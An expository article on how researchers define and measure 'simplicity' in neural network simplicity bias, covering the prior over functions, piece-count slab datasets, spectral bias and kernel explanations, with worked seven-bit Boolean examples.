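# What "simplicity" means in studies of neural network simplicity bias

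## What is claimed when neural networks are said to prefer simple solutions?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to arrive at simple solutions when many solutions would fit the training data equally well. Researchers use it to explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data often still give correct answers on new data. They also use it to explain why the same networks can go badly wrong when a superficial cue, such as the background of a photograph, no longer goes with the right answer. Both explanations depend on what "simple" means, and the literature offers at least six meanings. "Prefer" means only that networks arrive at some solutions far more often than others.

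### Networks and the functions they compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and an adjustable constant (also counted as a weight here), and applies a fixed non-linear step. The most common step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The network's function is the overall rule that maps inputs to outputs, as distinct from the weights that implement it.

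Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, worked with a network small enough to make the distinction concrete. It takes seven bits, passes them through two layers of 40 ReLU units and returns one bit, which requires about 2,000 weights. Seven bits allow 2^7 = 128 different inputs. A function on them is therefore a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such tables, about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. Four of these functions will serve as a running example:

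- First-bit returns the first of the seven bits and ignores the other six.
- Majority returns 1 when at least four of the seven bits are ones.
- Parity returns 1 when the number of ones is odd.
- The random function follows no rule. Toss a fair coin for each of the 128 inputs and write down the results, so that all 2^128 tables are equally likely.

First-bit and majority come from the theory of voting, where each bit is one voter's choice, so the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) list first-bit as a "dictator" function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses first-bit, majority and parity to study transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its version of parity returns 1 for an even number of ones instead of an odd number, which only swaps the two output labels.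 First-bit, majority and parity each return 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, and the random function does so on roughly 64, so a difference in simplicity between these functions cannot come from one of them returning 1 much more often than another.

Training sets the weights. It starts from weights drawn at random and uses a collection of examples, each an input with its correct output, or label. A loss function L assigns a number to the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

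w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here the gradient ∇L(w) gives how fast the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Unless the experimenter adds a penalty to the loss, this procedure includes no explicit preference for simplicity, so any bias toward simple solutions must come from the architecture, the starting weights or the path that the steps take.

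Such a bias is possible because many functions fit the same training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that agree with every training label. For any unseen input, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so a learner that picked one at random would, on average, do no better than chance on the test inputs.

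Very different rules can agree on a sizeable training set. First-bit, majority and parity give the same answer on 32 of the 128 seven-bit inputs: those that start with a one and contain five or seven ones, and those that start with a zero and contain none or two. Suppose that a network learns these 32 answers perfectly. Outside this training set, the rules disagree. Majority differs from the other two on 1000000, and parity differs from the other two on 1111000. Altogether, 2^96 functions fit the training set. To say that networks prefer simple functions is to predict how the network will answer the other 96 inputs, but the prediction has no content until someone specifies which of these functions is simplest.

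### What can be simple

"Simple" can describe a function, a set of weights, or an internal representation, meaning the numbers that the hidden units produce for each input. First-bit, for example, is presumably a simpler function than the random table, and a set of weights can be simple because it contains many zeros.

The simplicity of a network's weights is different from the simplicity of the function it computes, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying all the weights leading into a unit by ten and dividing all those leading out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* for measuring simplicity on the function itself. Their argument is sound for questions about the network's behaviour. Measurements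 on weights can still be useful, since gradient descent acts on weights, and a bias in how it changes them may be why the network learns a simple function.

A feature is a property of the input that carries information about the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates most of the pictures but fails on polar bears, while shape works better but needs a more complex boundary between the classes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example from earlier work, in which photographs of water birds and land birds can be classified by the bird itself or by whether there is water behind it.

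A feature can predict the label well and still be hard for a network to extract. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) follows Hermann and colleagues in calling ease of extraction "availability". Availability depends on the network, since a feature that one architecture extracts easily may be hard for another. The claim that networks use the most available feature is therefore weaker than the claim that they use the simplest one, unless simplicity can be judged without first watching the network learn.

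### Three claims under one name

Simplicity bias can mean, first, a property of untrained networks with random weights. If the weights are drawn at random many times, the share of draws for which the network computes a function f estimates that function's probability, P(f). These probabilities make up the prior over functions, and simplicity bias in this sense means that P(f) is much higher for simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the map from weights to functions the parameter-function map, and they sampled it for the seven-bit network with as many as 10^10 draws.

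Other work makes a claim about the order in which a network learns patterns. Testing it requires comparing the network with simpler and more complex candidates at several points during training. Nakkiran and colleagues did this in 2019 and, according to Paren's summary, found that networks trained with SGD learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one.

A claim about reliance describes how much a trained network's outputs change when one feature is scrambled and the rest are left alone. Shah and colleagues scramble a feature by replacing its value in each test example with its value in another, randomly chosen example, so that it no longer predicts the label. If this reduces accuracy on two balanced classes to 50%, while scrambling all the other features does not reduce accuracy, the network relies on that feature alone.

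The test needs features that can vary separately. The seven-bit functions do not provide them, because changing the first bit also changes the parity of the whole string. Shah and colleagues, and later Paren, build artificial data in which each feature occupies its own part of the input.

Published definitions differ on where the bias lies. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a tendency to prefer simple functions "even before training". Shah and colleagues define it as a tendency of training procedures such as SGD to find simple models. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes networks learning simpler patterns in preference to intricate details. A reader who treats these as one phenomenon will count evidence about random weights as evidence about trained networks, or the reverse. *Neural Redshift* (2024) objects to using trained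 networks as evidence about random weights, arguing that studies of trained networks mix the effects of architecture and optimisation, and that only an experiment without gradient descent can isolate the effect of architecture.

How much the starting weights affect a trained network can depend on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, a nine-layer network reached over 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap between the best and worst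 scales shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe there was no gap.

Das and colleagues' result shows that the influence of the starting weights depends on the training recipe. It does not show that training erases the prior over functions, because they tracked accuracy, not simplicity, and starting weights of every scale might share a bias that training preserves. Because the influence of the starting weights varies, a measurement on random weights needs a further argument to support a conclusion about a trained network. Mingard and colleagues supply such an argument for the seven-bit case, where the prior, combined with the training data, accurately predicted which functions SGD would find. It is much harder to check whether this holds for large networks trained on natural data, since nobody can list the functions.

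### Six notions and no agreed definition

The studies that follow use six main notions of simplicity. They differ in what they describe as well as in how they score it.

| Notion of "simple" | Object it describes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | A feature, together with the labels | Piece count: the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to classify optimally from that feature; one piece is simplest |
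| Low function frequency | A function | Split the function into waves and average their frequencies, giving stronger waves more weight |
| Low input sensitivity | A function | For functions of bits, average sensitivity: the average number of single-bit flips that change the output |
| Low rank | A weight matrix or an internal representation | Effective rank: roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the matrix's weight |
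| Short description length | A function, or a model together with the data it encodes | The number of bits needed in a stated coding scheme, or a compression score such as Lempel-Ziv complexity |
| Learned early | A pattern, within a particular training run | Learning order: when in training the network's outputs come to reflect the pattern |

The last row differs from the others because it describes what happens during training, not a property one could measure beforehand. If "simple" just means "learned early", then networks learn simple patterns first by definition. The claim becomes informative only when we use a measure of simplicity from one of the other rows.

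Some of the scores are also practical only in small or artificial settings. Paren remarks that piece count is hard to establish outside toy data. The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, but no procedure can compute it. Researchers use compression scores instead, and a poor compressor may miss a regularity that a short program would capture. The seven-bit functions are useful here because each is a finite table that one can score exhaustively for frequency, sensitivity and compressibility. Measuring rank still requires a particular network that implements the table.

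Researchers have acknowledged for years that simplicity has no single agreed definition. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on seven-bit functions. They found that the measures correlated but were sensitive to different regularities, and left open which best captures regularity in the real world. In 2020 Shah and colleagues wrote that the notion of simplicity "remains vague" and proposed piece count as a remedy, but it did not become the standard. Das and colleagues still describe the literature's notions as "inequivalent", and Zhang and colleagues have proposed another measure, which fits polynomials to a network's outputs along straight lines between data points and scores how much the higher-degree terms contribute.

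Paren likewise finds "no consensus" on the definition. The proposals he lists include piece count, low frequency and Kolmogorov complexity. Under others, a function is simple if a model with fewer parameters can learn it, if it depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input, or if it is easy to decode from a network before training. He does not think the disagreement matters much in practice. He argues that all these measures reflect how much information is needed to describe a function, and that they should correlate strongly except on carefully constructed functions.

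Paren does not test this expectation. The comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues supports it in part, for one small family of functions. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a reason for caution. It proves that random deep networks compute functions whose output stays the same even under large changes to the input. It argues that such functions should also be simple by the other usual measures, but that many functions that are simple by those measures are unlikely to come from a random network. Parity is a likely example, since one short sentence describes it completely, yet flipping any single bit reverses its output. Paren sets aside carefully constructed functions like parity, but most of the functions on which researchers have tested simplicity bias are of this kind, including the parities in his own experiments.

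## Is a simple feature one that a straight boundary can separate?

The best-known evidence that trained networks rely on the simplest feature also comes from constructed data. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label, and ranked the features by the shape of the boundary each one needs, counting a single straight boundary as the simplest. Networks trained on these data used only the simplest feature. These experiments don't establish whether the networks used it because its boundary is straight, and later work describes networks that use a feature with a curved boundary instead of a linearly separable one.

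Earlier theorists had studied linear networks on linearly separable data. On such data, SGD converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That classifier should withstand small changes to its input, but real networks often do not. Shah and colleagues therefore wanted data with both simple and complex features, on which a network could fit every label and still have a small margin.

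### Piece count and the datasets built on it

When a feature is a single number, each linear piece of the boundary is one cut on the number line, so the piece count is the fewest cuts that give the best accuracy the feature allows. First-bit needs one cut on the first bit, and majority needs one cut on the number of ones, between three and four. Parity alternates as the number of ones goes from zero to seven, so it needs seven cuts. First-bit and majority therefore have the same score, although majority depends on all seven bits. Parity's score also depends on using the number of ones as the feature, since any single bit alone predicts parity no better than chance.

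Shah and colleagues assemble their data from one-dimensional blocks. Each block is a rule for placing a number between −1 and 1 according to the label:

- In the linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. One cut at zero separates them.
- In the noisy linear block, a fraction p of the examples falls between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever the label. One cut is still the best available, but its accuracy is at most 1 − p/2.
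- In the k-slab block, the range holds k separate regions that alternate between the classes, so the piece count is k − 1.

The default settings give the blocks these dimensions:

| Block | Regions | Piece count | Width of each region | Gap between regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5-slab | 5 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 7-slab | 7 | 6 | about 0.11 | 0.2 |

In the 5-slab and 7-slab blocks, examples fall in the outermost regions less often than in the others. Shah and colleagues chose these frequencies to give the two classes equal variance, so that a network can't distinguish them by their average squared distance from zero.

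A dataset combines 50 such blocks, one per coordinate. LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and LMS-7 replaces the five-slabs with seven-slabs. MS-(5,7) has one five-slab coordinate, 49 seven-slab coordinates and no linear coordinate. Noisy LMS-7 has one noisy linear coordinate with p = 0.1, which can predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, and 49 seven-slab coordinates that each predict it perfectly. Before training, a random rotation mixes the coordinates, so each feature is a direction in the input space rather than a single input number.

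### Which features the networks used

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which scan the input with small filters) and recurrent networks (which read it as a sequence). They then used the scrambling test to measure reliance on the simplest feature and, separately, on all the other features at once. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well the network's outputs rank examples of one class above those of the other. A perfect ranking scores 1.0, and a random ranking scores 0.5 when the classes are balanced.

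On LMS-5, scrambling the linear feature reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, depending on the network, while scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00. On MS-(5,7), where the five-slab feature is the simplest, scrambling that feature reduced the AUC to 0.50, and scrambling the complex features left it at 1.00. Scrambling the complex features also left the distribution of the raw outputs unchanged, so they had no visible effect on the network's confidence. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units gave the same result on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

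The networks could have learned the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature and kept the number of examples the same, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features.

In noisy LMS-7, the linear feature is simpler than the slab features but predicts less accurately. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on this dataset, trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each. The best versions reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new examples, just under the maximum possible with the noisy linear feature alone. Scrambling that feature reduced accuracy to about 50%. The networks' accuracy was therefore about five percentage points lower than any one of the 49 slab features would have allowed.

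Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. Of the 40,000 training examples, about 4,000 lie in the band where the linear coordinate does not predict the label, and a single cut misclassifies about half of these. Most of the networks had memorised nearly all of these misclassified examples without learning the slab rule that would have accounted for their labels.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks look for the shortest description. Marty and colleagues model a learner as balancing the length of a rule's description against the length of the data's description given that rule. Their model predicts that more training data should move the learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once the complex rule shortens the data's description by more than it lengthens the rule's. In noisy LMS-7, the linear rule leaves about 4,000 labels to encode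 at one bit each, while a seven-slab rule leaves none and needs only five more cut points. By this rough count, an ideal compressor would have switched to the seven-slab rule long before 40,000 examples. Either a slab takes a network far more bits to describe than a list of cut points suggests, or the feature with the fewest pieces is not the one with the shortest total description here.

The usual training adjustments made no difference on the synthetic data. Shah and colleagues tried the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, four activation functions, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), and starting weights from a tenth to ten times the usual scale. They also averaged the outputs of up to ten networks on a version of noisy LMS-7 with more noise, but this did not help because the networks all relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes.

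Only the network's starting weights made some difference. In a public review of their paper, a referee asked Shah and colleagues what happens if a network already uses the complex feature when training begins. To find out, they trained a network on seven-slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on LMS-7. When the slab-trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the network ended up relying only on the linear feature. With a larger share, it still relied somewhat on the slabs, though much less than at the start. Even a network that started entirely from slab-trained weights, and so already classified the data well, came to rely on the linear feature too.

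### Why the slab weights barely grow

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a stripped-down dataset called LSN (linear, slab, noise). Its first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. Its second is a three-slab reduced to points: 0 for every negative example, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for a positive one. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

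f(x) = Σ v_j ReLU(w_j · x)

The output weights v_j stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the weights w_j. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when f(x) has the same sign as y and a magnitude of at least 1.

As long as every example still has a positive loss, one training step changes a unit's weight on the linear coordinate, w₁, and its weight on the slab coordinate, w₂, roughly as follows:

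w₁ ← w₁ + ηv/2

|w₂| ← at most (1 + η|v|/2) |w₂|

The linear coordinate always has the sign of the label, so all examples push w₁ the same way and it grows by a constant amount per step. On the slab coordinate, the positive examples at +1 and those at −1 push in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The net push is proportional to w₂, which starts out tiny. After about 4/η steps, w₁ has reached a size of about 2/√k, while the bound on w₂ has grown by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. By then the loss is almost zero, so the weights change little afterward. The final weight on the linear coordinate is larger than the weight on the slab coordinate by a factor of order √d or more, and the error on new examples is close to zero.

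The theorem assumes very small starting weights, a number of examples between roughly d² and a higher power of d, and a single pass over the data in a few large batches. It covers only one three-slab coordinate. In experiments, networks with ordinary starting weights and both layers trained behaved the same way, which suggests that the result also holds outside these conditions. In the case the theorem covers, the proof shows that the result arises because the linear coordinate correlates with the label and the slab coordinate does not. The number of pieces plays no direct part in the argument.

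### What the datasets cannot tell apart

In the MS-(5,7) dataset, no straight boundary separates either feature type, yet the networks relied entirely on the five-slab. A feature therefore does not have to be linearly separable for a network to prefer it. The theorem's correlation argument does not explain this result either, because five-slabs and seven-slabs are both symmetric around zero and neither correlates with the label.

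Lower piece count fits the result, but so do several other properties. In the table above, the regions become narrower as the piece count rises. A function that follows narrower regions oscillates faster, bends more often and takes more cut points to describe. The linear block is therefore simpler than the five-slab, and the five-slab simpler than the seven-slab, by piece count, function frequency and description length. Separating these notions would require a pair of features whose order depends on which notion is used, and Shah and colleagues' blocks include no such pair. For example, a three-slab with a very thin middle region has fewer pieces than a five-slab with wide regions, but a function that follows it has to change more sharply.

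They controlled for the gap between the classes by setting it to 0.2 in every noiseless block. In one other experiment, they made the gap in the five-slabs a third of the gap in the seven-slabs and used adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. Wherever this training succeeded, the network still relied on the five-slabs alone, so the wider gap in the seven-slabs evidently did not make up for their two extra pieces.

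Outside the synthetic data, simplicity is a matter of judgement. For the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, Shah and colleagues joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits scrambled and 1.00 with the photographs scrambled, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy with the photographs alone. Nobody measured a piece count for either half. The digits stand in for the linear block by analogy, and one referee called the assumption that they are simpler "intuitive but not otherwise justified".

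The same referee also pointed out that piece count is hard to measure outside constructed data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* similarly notes that scoring the linearity of a network's boundary depends on carefully controlled datasets. The referee further objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased learner fails. This is a fair objection to the claim that the bias harms accuracy in practice. It is a weaker objection to the finding that networks with very different architectures all settled on the same feature, because the way the data was constructed did not guarantee that result.

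### Theory without a linearly separable feature

Most proofs of simplicity bias assume that a straight boundary can separate the data. For instance, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses data in which one coordinate is linearly separable and the others are enough to classify the input without it. It describes the bias as reliance on a low-dimensional projection of the input. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop the assumption of linear separability in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*.

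They study a network with one hidden layer that starts from very small weights and follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. While the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero and each hidden unit develops as if the others did not exist. How fast a unit grows depends on the direction v of its incoming weights, through a function of the n training examples:

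G(v) = (1/2n) Σ y_i ReLU(v · x_i)

The proof uses a slightly smoothed version of ReLU. G measures how well a single unit pointing in direction v separates positive from negative examples. The units that end up pointing where the absolute value of G is largest outgrow the rest, which contribute almost nothing to the boundary. These directions depend on the data, not on the number of units, so even a very wide network behaves like a small one with one unit per direction through the middle of training.

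The two informative coordinates of the LSN data show how this fits with Shah and colleagues' theorem. G is 1/4 for a unit that points along the linear coordinate and 1/8 for one that points along the slab coordinate, which favours the linear coordinate. The same calculation favours fewer slabs, because G depends on how far apart the two classes are in their average distance from zero. With the default settings, this difference is about 0.18 for five slabs and 0.06 for seven. That agrees with the result on MS-(5,7), but the agreement is only suggestive because those experiments did not use the very small starting weights that the theory requires. If the explanation is right, the bias depends on how much of the label a single ReLU unit can pick up at the start of training. In these blocks, that amount falls as the number of pieces rises, but it need not do so in general.

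Tsoy and Konstantinov's result for the end of training covers only data with an XOR-like pattern. XOR is parity on two bits, and no straight boundary separates its classes. They prove that the bias can become extreme on such data if a network of four units converges in the way they assume and observe in experiments. "Simple" here means that the hidden units share a few directions, so the result does not rank features by piece count. It does show that a bias toward simplicity, in this sense, does not need a linearly separable feature. From their theory, they also expected that training to a very small loss would strengthen the bias and make a network harder to adapt to new tasks, and their experiments on MNIST-CIFAR images supported this.

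### Where the result depends on the optimiser or the architecture

According to Paren, Peters and colleagues (2026) also found extreme simplicity bias in transformers trained on functions that depend on only a few input bits, including parities. The bias was strong enough that one can construct noisy datasets from which the transformers fail to learn.

Whether a network relies only on a linear feature can depend on the optimizer. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the slabs with one negative cluster of points on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal position works like a linear feature and the vertical position like a three-slab feature. In a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the horizontal position, while Adam produced a bent boundary that used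 both. Because the clusters overlap slightly, the bent boundary is closer to the best possible one.

Their explanation fits the mechanism in Shah and colleagues' proof. Under gradient descent, a weight with a small gradient grows slowly. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Vasudeva and colleagues prove their result for the limiting case in which only the sign of the gradient counts. All weights then move by the same amount, so a small gradient no longer slows the growth of the weight on the slab-like feature.

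Shah and colleagues, however, found that networks trained with Adam ignored the slabs as completely as those trained with SGD. Two differences between the datasets could account for this. First, the linear feature in LMS-7 separates the classes perfectly, so using the slabs as well cannot improve accuracy, whereas with the overlapping clusters a network is more accurate if it uses both features. Second, Shah and colleagues rotate their data at random. After a rotation, no weight corresponds to only one feature, so equal steps for every weight no longer mean equal steps for every feature. If the rotation is the reason, Adam's advantage depends on each feature being aligned with a single input number.

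Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to overcome the bias on MNIST-CIFAR images by training networks in successive rounds, using a method that works on the singular values of the weight matrices, which give the strength of each matrix's main directions. The middle layers of networks from late rounds contained markedly more information about the photographs than those of networks from early rounds. But on images from outside the training distribution, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

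Networks usually favor features that a straight boundary can separate, and the clearest exception comes from the architecture. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) measured how strongly an untrained network's output responds to changes in each input direction, averaged over many random initializations. Fully connected networks respond about equally in all directions, while convolutional networks and vision transformers respond strongly in some and hardly at all in others.

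Movahedi and colleagues then trained networks on data with two features. One is linearly separable and lies along a single direction, and the other places the two classes on concentric circles, which a boundary needs at least three straight pieces to separate. They kept the circles in directions to which the network responds strongly and moved the linear feature from strong directions to weak ones. When the linear feature was in strong directions, the networks used it and could classify no better than chance from the circles. As the response to the linear feature weakened, they relied more on the circles. A feature's availability can thus matter more than the number of straight pieces its boundary needs. The networks relied on the linear feature when the architecture responded about equally to both. Shah and colleagues' random rotation creates roughly that condition, because it gives no feature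 a systematically favoured direction.

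## Is a simple function one that varies slowly?

Shah and colleagues' slab features differ in function frequency as well as in piece count. Function frequency is how rapidly a function's output oscillates as its input changes. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called "spectral bias". Many untrained networks also compute slowly varying functions. Both tendencies depend on the activation function, and spectral bias also depends on where the training data lie.

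### Splitting a function into waves

The Fourier transform splits a function into sine waves. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the strength of the wave that completes k cycles is the magnitude of

f̃(k) = ∫ f(z) e^(−2πikz) dz

The function f(z) = sin(2π·5z) + ½ sin(2π·50z) is a wave of five cycles with a ripple of 50 cycles on top. The average frequency, weighted by the amplitude of each wave, is (1 × 5 + ½ × 50) / (1 + ½) = 20. Without the ripple, it would be 5.

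For functions of bits, with outputs written as +1 and −1, the waves are the parities of subsets of the bits, and the frequency is the number of bits in the subset. First-bit is a single wave of frequency 1. Parity on all seven bits is a single wave of frequency 7, the highest possible. Majority is a mixture, with about 68% of its squared strength at frequency 1 and the rest at frequencies 3, 5 and 7. Function frequency therefore ranks first-bit as simpler than majority, although the two have the same piece count. (Averaging these frequencies by squared strength gives exactly the function's average sensitivity.)

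### Slow waves come first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. During training, the waves appeared in the network's output in order of frequency, slowest first. The order was the same when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest, even though fitting the fastest wave first would have removed far more of the error.

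Rahaman and colleagues then moved the weights of trained networks in random directions. The fast waves faded after much smaller changes than the slow ones did. They infer that only a small volume of weight space produces fast waves, which connects the order of learning to the prior over functions. If so, networks with random weights should rarely compute rapidly varying functions.

To explain why networks learn slow waves before fast ones, they derive the exact Fourier transform of a ReLU network, which computes a function made of linear pieces. With d inputs, the function's waves weaken as the frequency k rises, at a rate between 1/k² and 1/k^(d+1) depending on the direction. The number of pieces and the steepest slope limit how strong the fast waves can be, and the size of the weights limits that slope. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so strong fast waves can't appear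 at once. In the experiments, the weights did grow as the faster waves appeared. This argument limits how strong fast waves can be early in training, but it doesn't prove that the waves must arrive in order.

A full Fourier transform is infeasible for images because it would need a grid covering every combination of 784 pixel values. Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave, β sin(k‖x‖), to the labels of MNIST digits, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, and measured the network's error against the clean labels. Slowly varying noise did lasting harm because the network fitted it readily. Fast-varying noise barely affected the lowest error the network reached, because the network learned the true labels before the noise.

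### The same labels on a circle and on a flower

Rahaman and colleagues also found that the way the data lie in input space changes which labels are easy to learn. They placed points on a closed curve in the plane. A point at position z along the curve, with z between 0 and 1, lies at the angle 2πz and at this distance from the centre:

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

With L = 0 the curve is a circle, and with L = 20 it is a flower with 20 petals. The target value depended only on z, the position along the curve, so it followed the same pattern on every curve, but the network received only the two coordinates of each point. The network learned waves of up to 200 cycles more easily when the flower had more petals. More petals also made learning easier when a threshold turned a single wave into two classes.

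Suppose the target is sin(2π·20z), which completes 20 cycles along the curve. On the flower with 20 petals, the target equals 2(R − 1), so it rises steadily with the distance R from the centre, and one circle separates its positive values from its negative ones. On the plain circle, every point is the same distance from the centre, and the network's output has to change sign 40 times on the way round.

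In general, the frequency along the curve is roughly the frequency in input space multiplied by how fast the curve moves through that space. A function that varies slowly over the input space can therefore change rapidly along a curve that folds back and forth. Natural images probably occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values. If they do, a label that changes often within that part may still be a slowly varying function of the pixels.

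### The kernel account

Theorists have a second explanation of spectral bias, which applies to very wide networks. Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the error on training example i, and let the loss be ½ Σ r_i². If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the weights move at the rate −∇L, and the chain rule gives

dr_i/dt = −Σ_j K_ij r_j, where K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

These gradients are with respect to the weights. K_ij is large when a change in the weights that raises the output for x_i also raises it for x_j. K is the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that K stays almost constant.

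With K constant, the error splits into parts that shrink independently. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples that K multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue λ. If c is the amount of this pattern in the current error, then dc/dt = −λc, and so

c(t) = c(0) e^(−λt)

c falls to 5% of its starting value after a time of ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. This takes about 3 time units for a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 and about 300 for one with an eigenvalue of 0.01. If training stops at time 3, the network has learned almost all of the first pattern but very little of the second, because the error has fallen by 95% on the first and only 3% on the second.

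In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove that training splits up in this way along the kernel's eigenfunctions, the counterparts of eigenvectors for a continuous range of inputs. Their derivation, which does not involve frequency, implies that networks learn patterns with larger eigenvalues first. Networks therefore learn in order of frequency only if slower waves have larger eigenvalues.

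Cao and colleagues studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions are then spherical harmonics, which on a circle are ordinary sine and cosine waves. The researchers showed that wide networks more easily learn the lower-degree harmonics, which vary more slowly.

If the data are uneven, a network can learn some higher frequencies before lower ones. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, summarise work by Basri and colleagues, who found that networks learn faster where training examples are denser, and that the learned function reaches higher frequencies in those regions during training. A network can thus learn a fast wave in a dense region before a slower one in a sparse region.

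The architecture can also disturb the order, so that a network can fit a faster wave but not a slower one. This happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no added constants. Because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x. On a circle, the wave cos 3θ has opposite values at opposite points, so its difference is 2 cos 3θ. This is not linear in x, so the network can never fit the wave. It can fit the faster wave cos 4θ, which has equal values at opposite points and therefore a difference of zero. The eigenvalue is zero for three cycles and positive for four. Adding constants to the units removes the exception.

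Spectral bias also depends on the activation function. *Neural Redshift* cites kernel work that found this bias with ReLU units but not with sigmoidal ones, whose output levels off at both ends. The same work found effects of depth and weight size. All of these results assume that the kernel stays fixed during training. With the very small starting weights in Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory, the kernel changes, so its starting eigenvalues no longer determine what the network learns first.

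### Function frequency in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested whether the bias also appears in modern image classifiers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after moving an oscillating share of the label probability from the correct class to the others. The networks fitted slow oscillations almost immediately and never fitted the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily than narrow ones.

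Their other method needs no change to the labels. They blended one test image gradually into another, recorded the network's output at 50 to 100 steps, and computed the Fourier transform of those outputs. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the outputs varied faster between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. More accurate networks had a wider gap between the two. "Slow first, fast later" is therefore an incomplete description of a classifier, because the function became smoother in one part of input space and rougher in another. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the gap also grew, but in some networks the variation within classes rose too.

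### Frequency in the function and frequency in the picture

Images also have frequencies, which describe how fine their detail is. Smooth skies are low-frequency, while sharp edges and fine textures are high-frequency. Image frequency is independent of function frequency. For example, a function that measures the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard pattern depends only on the finest detail, but it is linear in the pixels and so varies as slowly as a non-constant function can. A function whose output depends on whether the average brightness, rounded to a whole number, is odd or even uses only the coarsest property of the image, but its output flips each time the rounded average changes by one.

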